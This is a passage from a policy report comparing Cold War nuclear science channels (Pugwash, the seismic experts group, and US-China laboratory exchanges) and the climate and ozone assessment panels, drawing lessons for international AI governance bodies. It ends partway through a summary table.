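Even the oldest of the AI cases, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, is too recent to show how a large change in the balance of power affects such a channel. Nuclear scientists from rival countries built similar channels much earlier. They also discussed a technology that their governments thought decisive, and the balance of power between those governments changed a great deal over the years.

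### Pugwash and the ABM Treaty

In 1957 twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity at the time to discuss nuclear policy with each other. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting, which grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of unofficial meetings that continues today.

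Much of Pugwash's reputation for influence rests on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the right to defend their whole territory against nuclear missiles. Each could protect its capital and one missile site, and in 1974 they cut this to one or the other. American scientists had two reasons for wanting such limits:

- If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences.
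- In a crisis, each country would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University who worked in the Soviet archives, argues in *Unarmed Forces* that Pugwash helped persuade the Soviet Union to adopt this view. His argument depends on three claims, with weaker evidence for each successive one: that the Americans persuaded Soviet scientists, that those scientists influenced their leaders, and that the leaders would otherwise have decided differently.

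There is good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. At first they did not accept the American idea that both sides should keep the ability to retaliate, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019). In 1964, von Hippel recalls in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists proposed to senior Soviet colleagues a treaty limiting missile defences. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical that January but more sympathetic later in the year, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), which tested Evangelista's argument claim by claim. Two Americans who met him before and after thought informal meetings in between had caused the change.

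It is much less clear what the Soviet scientists told their leaders. Some had personal connections to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, or to people he respected, but there is very little evidence that they appealed to him directly. Evangelista said in 1994 that the archives held less than one might hope, according to interview notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He did find a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, head of the Soviet Pugwash group. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) shows that Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. But he was trying to justify continued support from the Soviet state, which gave him a strong incentive to list as many agreements as possible.

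Soviet leaders at least knew about the argument. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limits while a military official in the same delegation opposed them. Their disagreement caught the leaders' attention. That December, government officials also attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

The Soviet Union might have signed even without the scientists' warnings. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. Soviet advisers may already have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case Brezhnev gave up almost nothing for an agreement he wanted for other reasons. Or some advisers may still have been optimistic, and the scientists' warnings were decisive. Soviet leaders could also have heard the same warnings from American officials during the negotiations. They repeated the American reasoning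 in public and in private, but perhaps only to show that they were ready to bargain.

One reader objected that Rani calls the treaty a "big win" for track two while giving only even odds that the scientists were needed. The phrase seems too strong, though even odds of having been decisive for a major treaty would be a remarkable record for a series of conferences. Another reader, writing a doctorate on arms control, warned against judging track two by its most famous success. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such dialogues can achieve at their best, which matters if a few successes account for most of their value. That is a reasonable defence, but it means that Pugwash is weak evidence of what a typical dialogue achieves.

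The Pugwash conferences support only some of the usual theories about how such channels work. The participants came to trust one another, and frequent contact let the Americans repeat and adapt their argument. But the Americans arrived with the idea of limiting missile defences, so the participants did not invent it there. The two governments also did not use the conferences to exchange information about their missile programmes.

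### Whom leaders listen to

In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) argues that the structure of each state decides whether experts are heard. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. A few top Soviet leaders could also adopt a proposal without winning over a legislature. When the system opened up after 1989, advocates of disarmament became freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them carried out.

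The second round of the argument over missile defence fits this account fairly well. After Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov formed a committee of Soviet scientists. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, studies led by Velikhov's deputy, Roald Sagdeev, recommended that the Soviet Union develop cheaper countermeasures instead of copying SDI. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told the Soviets that cuts in offensive missiles would destroy support for SDI in the United States and would work better than further legal assurances about the ABM Treaty.

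Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) object that scholars who credit ideas, including Evangelista, have neglected the Soviet economy. A government that can't afford an arms race is likely to welcome arguments against having one. Evangelista does list economic costs among the causes, along with memories of the Second World War, so the disagreement is about how much the economy mattered. Economic pressure could explain why Soviet leaders wanted restraint, and the scientists could still have influenced the kind they chose.

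Drawing on Soviet documents, Podvig (2013) finds that negotiating positions came out of bargaining among the military, the defence industry and political leaders. That makes it less likely that a scientist could change Soviet policy by persuading the top leader alone. But *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, also by Podvig, concludes that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control, which weakens the popular rival view that American pressure was responsible.

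Evangelista lists parity, or roughly equal nuclear strength, among the factors that influenced cooperation between American and Soviet scientists. The Soviet Union was catching up when it negotiated the ABM Treaty. If parity made limits easier to accept, a loss of American superiority need not harm unofficial dialogue and may even help it. Evangelista doubts that this applies neatly to China. He asks whether Beijing would favour nuclear restraint before it reached parity, and whether Chinese scientists have the access that Soviet scientists had. He also notes that Americans and Chinese now have many other ways to meet, so contacts between scientists are less special than they were in 1957.

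Pugwash has lasted through the Vietnam War, the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and the end of the Soviet Union. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 with its co-founder Joseph Rotblat. Better evidence that such ties keep their value is that both sides still knew whom to ask after Reagan's announcement, more than a decade after the ABM Treaty. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes how Velikhov's committee wrote to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence. Stone, who had made the case for the treaty on five trips to Moscow in the late 1960s, drafted the reply. Within weeks the Soviets invited the Americans to Moscow.

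They managed this although neither side was fully independent. The Soviet government chose its delegates and tried to dictate their positions, and in the early 1960s the US State Department barred some official advisers from separate Pugwash meetings with Soviet scientists. Government control made frank discussion harder, but it also meant officials were paying attention.

### Twenty years of listening for explosions

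Verifying a ban on underground nuclear tests requires measuring seismic waves to tell explosions from earthquakes. Governments readily argued over these measurements. After an American underground test in September 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected it no more than 400 km away, then changed the figure to 3,700 km when scientists protested. The following year, experts in Geneva discussed a worldwide system of up to 170 monitoring posts, which was never built.

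*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an affectionate history by a former Italian participant, traces the Group of Scientific Experts to another Geneva meeting, in July 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. The main disarmament conference in Geneva created one on 22 July 1976, and it first met less than two weeks later.

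Governments asked the experts only what seismic stations, communications and data centres a monitoring system would need, not whether to ban tests or whether any country was cheating. Experts from more than 50 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and eventually China, took part over the years, and they had to agree unanimously on every report and procedure.

The group distinguished two kinds of data. Level I data were short measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and size. Level II data were mainly full recordings of the waves, which stations would send only on request because they were so much larger. The experts then tried out their designs in three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes:

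| Date | What the stations sent | How the experts handled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Level I data, mainly over the world's weather-service network | a simple version of several linked data centres |
| 1991 | both levels, over high-speed links | up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | data from a planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations | a prototype of one central international data centre |

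Earthquakes were a good choice because they happen every day and reveal no military secrets. The AI safety institutes made a similar choice when they compared their methods on school maths problems.

The nuclear powers made little progress towards a full test ban in the 1980s, but the group kept meeting. It held nine sessions between February 1980 and March 1984. Its chairman, Ulf Ericsson, died in November 1982, and within three months the members unanimously elected Dahlman to replace him. By August 1991 the group had reached its thirty-second session, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). The narrow mandate probably helped, since a government could send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding anything about its weapons. The members also seem to have enjoyed the meetings, and Donald Springer, an American member, used to invite everyone to a reception at his hotel once a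 session.

When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the mid-1990s, they had a tested design to work from. The treaty's monitoring system detects seismic waves, radioactive material, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air. Ringdal (1996) wrote during the negotiations that the seismic part was the most developed of the four, largely because of the group's work. Frode Ringdal had been the group's scientific secretary from the beginning, so he was not a neutral judge. The comparison is still useful, because the same governments were negotiating over all four technologies at once and only seismology had a standing international group behind it. Seismology also had other advantages, including a long civilian history, so the group's work was not the only reason it was ahead.

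This is clearer evidence of uptake than exists for any of the AI channels, and the case for crediting the group is also stronger. Without the group, negotiators would almost certainly still have chosen seismometers, but they would have had to settle the design and argue about whether it worked while negotiating the treaty. There is no sign that the group made governments want a ban. The group's history supports the view that experts mostly help governments do what they have already decided to do, although these experts started work almost two decades before the decision.

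The work has also outlasted much of the political support for the treaty. The United States and China signed it in 1996 but have not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. The monitoring system runs anyway, under a preparatory commission, and handles 36 gigabytes of data a day, compared with 3.1 megabytes in the 1991 test. Some of the people stayed too. Ringdal worked on verification for the commission's working group from 1997 to 2016, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute he once directed. This is close to what Haas's theory predicts, which is that experts move into an institution and their methods become part of its routine. American leverage doesn't seem to explain it, because every participant had a veto and Sweden supplied both chairmen.

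### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country, something the official group had not achieved. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that by mid-July American scientists had installed about a dozen instruments near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet test site.

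The project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The stations would also help scientists estimate the size of explosions under the existing limit of 150 kilotons. Soviet and American staff ran the Kazakh stations together, and in September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions to test the instruments' sensitivity.

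NRDC had no leverage over the Soviet Union. The Soviet government let it in because it had suspended its own nuclear tests in 1985, wanted the United States to do the same, and gained from looking open. Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the agreement for NRDC, said the Soviets strongly supported the project. The scientists probably didn't change what Soviet leaders wanted, but they gave those leaders a way to prove it that American officials could not easily dismiss. Evangelista counts the acceptance of intrusive on-site inspections among the successes or partial successes of unofficial contacts. The project did not bring about a test ban, which took another ten years.

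A government may be more willing to let in foreign scientists than foreign officials, at least when it has a political reason to show something, but the access lasts only as long as that reason does. *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) dates the joint work to 1986–1989.

### The weapons laboratories

The exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories went much worse. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is its fullest history. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. He was the exchange's leading American advocate, so his account is first-hand but not impartial.

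Chinese scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since 1978, and in return Americans saw much of China's weapons complex, including the Lop Nur test site. Both sides gained from these visits. According to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what the Americans learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions. Only two of the five Americans who went in 1990 were weapons scientists, as their hosts knew. The other three came from intelligence work.

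In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Energy Department to establish formal contacts between the laboratories. Hecker wanted broad scientific cooperation to build enough trust to discuss the safety of the weapons themselves. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to guard and track nuclear material.

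(Openness had its limits on the Chinese side too. While Hecker was visiting the main Chinese weapons laboratory in October 1994, his hosts' colleagues carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur. He didn't know.)

The programme collapsed a few months after the Beijing demonstration. Congress had set up a committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate whether two American satellite companies, Loral and Hughes, had passed missile technology to China, and the committee then turned to the weapons laboratories. It adopted a classified report on 30 December 1998 and released a public version on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. Its members suggested that the laboratory exchange had allowed uncontrolled contact between weapons scientists, but *Cox report and the US-China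 arms control technical exchange program* states that elaborate controls were in place from the start.

Some of the alarm was justified. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and thought China had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. But no one, including the panel, has shown that the secrets leaked through the exchange, and the panel pointed out that scientific contacts could help with safety and nonproliferation. Congress paid little attention. American officials discouraged contact, and Beijing cut off the Energy Department's laboratories.

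Attempts to restart the exchange failed over the word "beneficial". General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian had personal reasons to insist, because the American report had humiliated the scientists who built China's weapons, and many people in China also believed it. *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (Nextgov, 2014) found the programme still suspended after 15 years. According to Hecker, it has not recovered since.

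### What survived

Several other contacts continued, mostly because they did not involve the weapons laboratories directly. American and Chinese regulators kept working together on civilian reactor safety. Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting the US National Academies and John Lewis, a China specialist at Stanford University, in track 1.5 talks. Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and could then hold workshops with the Chinese scientists who had been unable to work with him at Los Alamos.

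Practical work resumed with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and they later created a nuclear security training centre, which opened in March 2016. The centre came out of President Obama's nuclear security summits, so it can't be credited to the laboratory exchange alone, but veterans of that exchange had been teaching and demonstrating the same methods for years.

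Hecker believes that all this greatly improved security at every Chinese nuclear site. But elsewhere in the same history he admits that Americans don't know how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost contact with it. The more cautious statement seems right, since there is good evidence of adoption in the civilian sector but only a plausible guess about the military sites that worried him most. Hecker also cites Brad Roberts's assessment that the track 1.5 talks improved mutual understanding without producing lasting changes in policy.

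In the 1990s the United States was far ahead, with 1,054 nuclear tests to China's 45 or so, and the Chinese were eager to learn, but this leverage did not persuade Qian to drop his conditions or save the exchange. China also had an alternative, since its weapons scientists had been working with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. They went on to build a modern research complex largely on their own, and the United States lost one of its few ways of seeing their work. Withholding contact therefore seems to have given Washington little influence over China's programme, although a longer exchange might also have taught China more.

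### How AI differs

Governments employed the weapons scientists and owned their laboratories, so a letter from one official could open the laboratories. But private companies develop the leading AI models. Officials can put pressure on these companies, but the people who understand the systems best work for firms with commercial secrets to protect. The Cox committee began by investigating two companies and ended up bringing down an unrelated government programme. An AI dialogue faces the same risk, especially since Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models.

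Speed is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the seismologists' approach for AI. The seismologists took eight years to reach their first large test. That pace was workable because an earthquake in 1984 produced the same kinds of waves as one in 1976, and better computers and communications improved their system without making the basic method obsolete. AI evaluators lack that stability because new kinds of system, such as agents, need new kinds of test.

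The seismologists also had a physical signal that crosses borders whether or not a government cooperates. In a 1969 study, experts from ten countries concluded that stations could easily detect explosions of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world. Small explosions were harder to detect, particularly if the tester muffled them, but everyone knew what to look for. Training a dangerous AI model leaves no agreed signal of this kind. A data centre uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, but its size and power use don't show what a model can do. Someone has to test the model, and testers from friendly governments have got different scores from the same one. A standing technical group with a narrow mandate still looks worth trying, but its members would first have to agree on what to measure.

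## Climate and ozone assessments

Climate scientists have a much broader question to answer than the seismologists in Geneva did. Governments eventually wanted the seismologists' answer, but many dislike what climate scientists tell them. Since 1988 climate scientists have worked through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which now has 195 member governments. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Each assessment cycle usually takes five to seven years, and governments then negotiate over the summary. Three panels on the ozone layer formally began in 1989, for a treaty that has had much better results.

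### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments decide whether to produce a report, when it is due and what its outline should include. Scientists then write it in three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to reduce emissions. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors, 50 review editors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 report on physical science.

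Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* of its reports, drafts generally go through three stages of review. Experts comment first, normally for eight weeks, then experts and governments comment, and finally governments comment on the summary for policymakers. The IPCC also assigns each chapter two to four review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered the comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies, but do not draft any of it themselves (IPCC, 2024).

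Governments endorse the report in three ways, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024). They "approve" the summary for policymakers line by line. They "adopt" the synthesis report (which combines the three groups' findings) section by section. They "accept" the long underlying chapters without discussing the wording. Governments therefore negotiate the wording of only a few dozen pages out of thousands, but those are the pages officials are most likely to read.

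An approval session usually takes a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the process, based partly on observing the IPCC's meetings between 2014 and 2022. The report's authors sit on a podium and answer delegates' objections to each sentence. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they talk to the authors at the back of the room. If many are, the chair sends the sentence to a separate group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The session moves on when nobody asks to speak. If governments can't agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

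IPCC authors have a near-veto over changes, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if it overruled them. The philosopher John Broome recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a report in 2014, but became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

### What approval gains and what it costs

The main benefit of line-by-line approval is that governments accept the summary. A government that has agreed to every line can't easily dispute it later in treaty negotiations, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some usefully test overly abstract statements against reality.

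This acceptance has limits. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's climate summit it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. So line-by-line approval would not necessarily have kept the United States supporting the International AI Safety Report.

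Governments add caveats and vague terms to the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, and oil-producing countries have at times opposed the words "fossil fuel" in outlines. In 2014, governments fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on whether the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both subjects affected the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. The full chapters are less diluted, and several researchers want the IPCC to give the chapters more prominence.

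Requiring consensus also causes delays. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on dates for the next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They disagreed mainly over whether all three should be ready for the global stocktake, a Paris Agreement progress review that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in asking for the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come afterwards.

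An oil exporter has an obvious reason to prefer a late report, but a better argument for delay is that the authors, whom the IPCC selected only in August 2025, would otherwise have less than three years (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). Supporters of a slower schedule say that science should not have to fit a political calendar.

The governments had also failed to agree on a budget. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), they agreed on a 2027 budget at a resumed session that ended on 4 December and postponed talks on the timetable until March. The session ended less than a month before the funding problem became critical. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the IPCC could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

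The IPCC has kept working although the United States has largely left climate diplomacy. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that the country refused to take part in the last two climate summits. But the deadlock over the timetable comes from the IPCC's consensus rule, which gives governments a reason to stand by the text and also lets a few of them delay the rest.

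### Setting the agenda

The IPCC finished its first assessment in 1990. That December the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention, and more than 150 states took part in five sessions between February 1991 and May 1992, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Establishment of the INC/FCCC*. Governments signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The 1990 report gave the negotiators a shared account of the problem, and historians of the convention usually give it much of the credit for the agreement.

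The IPCC's report was only one cause of the negotiations. Governments had created the IPCC because they were already worried about the climate, so they would probably have negotiated something without the report. The IPCC also lost part of its role. It was at first supposed to compare possible policies as well as assess the science (Pearce and Mahony 2023), but some developing countries feared that the West, which dominated climate science, would use this arrangement to dictate climate policy. The General Assembly's committee gave them a separate place to negotiate, and the IPCC went back to concentrating on science.

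The IPCC's later influence on treaties is easier to document. Its 2013–14 assessment informed the temperature limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Governments then invited the IPCC to write the special report on 1.5°C and agreed to use its assessments in the global stocktake. A week after the special report came out in October 2018, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether the country needed a stricter target. In June 2019, Parliament made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal requirement. The advisers did their own analysis and public pressure was growing, but there is a short, documented path from the assessment to the law, and the International AI Safety Report has no comparable one.

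### Changing behaviour

Emissions still kept rising. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That is over 50% more than in 1990. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable, at least temporarily. Current national pledges would cut emissions by 5–8% between 2025 and 2030, but even the most favourable path back to 1.5°C requires an 18% cut.

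However, growth in total carbon dioxide emissions has slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet about two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. Fossil emissions will probably fall slightly in 2026, but Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) attributes this largely to the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

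An assessment can therefore succeed at setting the agenda and still do little to change behaviour. Scientists set the agenda by convincing officials that a problem deserves negotiations and a target, but changing behaviour means closing power stations or buying different cars, and a report makes neither cheaper. The IPCC may still have helped indirectly, because governments that accepted its findings subsidised solar panels and batteries while they were expensive. Nobody can say how much higher emissions would have been without it. But scientific agreement is not enough to change behaviour, since governments have agreed on the basic science for three decades without acting on most of what it implies.

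### The ozone panels

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 6 requires them to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, using up-to-date scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. UNEP lists three panels that provide this information, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

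This gave the experts something the IPCC has mostly lacked, which is readers who had to make a specific decision by a known date. The cycle works roughly as follows:

1. The panels report on the state of the ozone layer, the damage that its loss causes and the available substitutes.
2. Governments compare the report with the existing limits on each chemical.
3. If they agree that a limit is too weak, they can tighten it by an "adjustment", which binds all parties without a new round of ratification.
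4. They can add new chemicals through an amendment, which each country must ratify.

Governments used these powers repeatedly. In Copenhagen in 1992 they tightened existing schedules and added controls on methyl bromide and two other groups of chemicals, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025). In 1997 they tightened the schedules again and created a licensing system for trade. They later agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced ozone-destroying chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. The panels are still in use, and the technology panel's latest report informed governments' discussions in July 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

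The technology panel may be the most unusual part of the system, because many of its experts have come from the industries that used the chemicals. They could tell governments how soon a refrigerator maker or an electronics factory could stop using those chemicals. Climate negotiators knew for years that emissions had to fall, but they had much less agreed advice about how fast each industry could cut them.

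### Did the science matter, or the substitutes?

The economist Scott Barrett and others explain the ozone treaty's success mainly by incentives. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes looked achievable, and the large producers were well placed to sell them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs, even if no other country acted. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund created in 1990 covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. In this account, governments would have acted on much weaker science, and even an excellent assessment would have achieved little without cheap substitutes.

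The dates give this account some support. The Montreal Protocol dates from 1987, but governments did not formally establish its assessment panels until 1989, according to UNEP, so the panels could have influenced only the later tightening of the treaty.

But the incentives depended on earlier scientific assessments. The benefits to the US were mostly avoided skin cancers, which nobody could have estimated without knowing how CFCs affect ozone and how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground. DuPont's behaviour is also hard to explain by costs alone, because it changed its position within three weeks, and its costs can't have changed much in that time. In early March 1988 its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, days after an international panel led by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over populated parts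 of the world, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Most plausibly, the science persuaded governments and companies that large cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals were worthwhile, while substitutes and the small number of producers made the cuts possible. The climate record fits this explanation. Climate scientists' warnings were at least as thorough, but fossil fuels have millions of users and cheap alternatives arrived late. Emissions growth slowed noticeably once solar panels and batteries became affordable.

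Leverage also mattered, because in 1987 rich countries controlled most production of these chemicals and could threaten to cut off trade or offer money. They lost that control as China became a major producer, but the treaty still works. In 2018 scientists monitoring the air found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers. China had its own reasons to enforce a treaty it had joined, and foreign scientists could detect the gas without China's permission.

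### Relevant, credible and legitimate

A group of researchers centred on Harvard looked for a more general explanation of why some assessments influence policy and others do not. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, conclude that people change their decisions because of an assessment when they judge it to be

- relevant (the researchers say "salient"), because it bears on a choice they face;
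- credible, because they trust the evidence and the reasoning;
- legitimate, because they think the process was fair and took their interests into account.

Users make these judgements, and they may disagree about the same report. The developing countries that were uneasy in 1990 could accept that the IPCC's physics was sound and still object to who had written the report. The rules on who takes part, how the experts frame the question and what they include affect all three judgements.

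The evidence comes from comparing cases. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, examines water management in the United States, international farm research, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. Related case studies covered sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii, toxic pollutants, and the use of international assessments in eastern Europe. Because the cases are so varied, the finding is less likely to apply only to climate treaties.

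The researchers also found that improving one quality of an assessment can harm another. For example, governments find an IPCC text more legitimate when they have negotiated it during approval, but the caveats they add can make it less relevant. A report that arrived after the stocktake would be even less relevant, even if its science were good.

The finding has two weaknesses. First, researchers usually judged the three qualities after they knew whether an assessment had worked, and officials who act on a report have a reason to call it credible afterwards. Second, the qualities seem to help an assessment get heard more than they help it change behaviour. Most governments seem to think the IPCC's reports are credible and legitimate, but emissions have still risen.

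### Applying the lessons to AI

The fullest attempt to apply this experience to AI came from a workshop that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held in July 2024. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argue that no single body could do everything. If every country takes part, the work slows down. If experts insist on peer-reviewed research, they miss the companies' newest results. (One of the paper's many authors, Kwan Yee Ng, also helped write the International AI Safety Report, so this was not purely an outside view.)

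They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every several years on the IPCC's model, with governments involved in the text. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with a permanent host outside the UN. They considered three hosts: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries. They rated the network "strong" for withstanding political disputes but "weak" on global inclusion. Both ratings look right so far, although the network survived partly because it dropped "safety" from its name.

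Governments did not follow the main recommendation. The UN negotiations produced a panel that reports every year and whose findings governments do not approve. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls those negotiations "arduous". The panel is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose drafts governments review but cannot veto. Pouget and colleagues had thought that model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards.

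The UN's choice now looks better than the consensus-based panel that had been recommended, at least on speed. A need for consensus would have given both the United States and China a way to block the panel, and the IPCC's six failures to agree on a timetable show how a few governments can use that power. The UN's AI panel could not have published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within two months if governments had negotiated every line. But no government has agreed to the panel's findings, as governments do with the IPCC's, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

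Britain still hosts the yearly report, an arrangement that Pouget and colleagues had accepted only until a permanent host was ready.

Many people object that climate science is a poor model for AI. The basic physics of warming has changed little since 1990, so a five-year-old IPCC report is still useful, while a report on AI can be out of date within months. Climate scientists can also take their own measurements, whereas companies own much of the best evidence about AI. Pouget and colleagues accept most of this, and suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect sensitive data from companies and pass on a filtered version. AI safety institutes might do this if they could share what they learned.

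The objection is convincing against the IPCC's pace and its reliance on published research. It is weaker against the ozone panels, which included industry experts and reported to governments that were about to review specific limits. A four-year interval would be far too long for AI, but governments could shorten it, for example by agreeing to review every six months the level of hacking ability at which a model needs testing before release. The harder problem is that they have not yet agreed on any such level, so an AI panel has no limit to help them tighten.

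## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below puts the four questions to eleven channels. "Unknown" means that public evidence is missing, not that the answer is no.

| Channel | Did it continue after support fell? | Did anyone use its output? | Did the channel cause the result? | Did the effect depend on leverage? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, after the United States declined to sign; untested without Britain | A Californian working group cited it | Probably not | No sign of it |
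| UN scientific panel | Yes, after the United States voted against it; funding untested | Unknown, beyond discussion in Geneva | Unknown | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes, without "safety" in its name | Two members built joint tests; an industry body cited its findings | Yes for the tests; unknown for companies | Only for access to unreleased models |
| IDAIS | Untested, since no government sponsors it | Singapore held similar meetings; no known policy | Unknown | Unknown |
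| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Yes, through three US administrations | Possibly in the Lima statement | Unknown | Unknown |
| Official US–China AI talks | No; they lapsed after May 2024 and resumed in 2026 | Both governments plan an incident channel | Partly; the leaders had already decided to talk | Probably not |
| Pugwash | Yes | Possibly in the ABM Treaty | About even odds | Probably not |
| Group of Scientific Experts (seismologists) | Yes, through the stalled 1980s | Yes, in test-ban monitoring | Yes for the design, not for the ban | No |
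| US–China weapons laboratories | No | Chinese civilian sites improved their security | Partly | Unknown |
| IPCC | Yes, though short of money | Yes, in the Paris Agreement and British law | Partly | Little sign of it |
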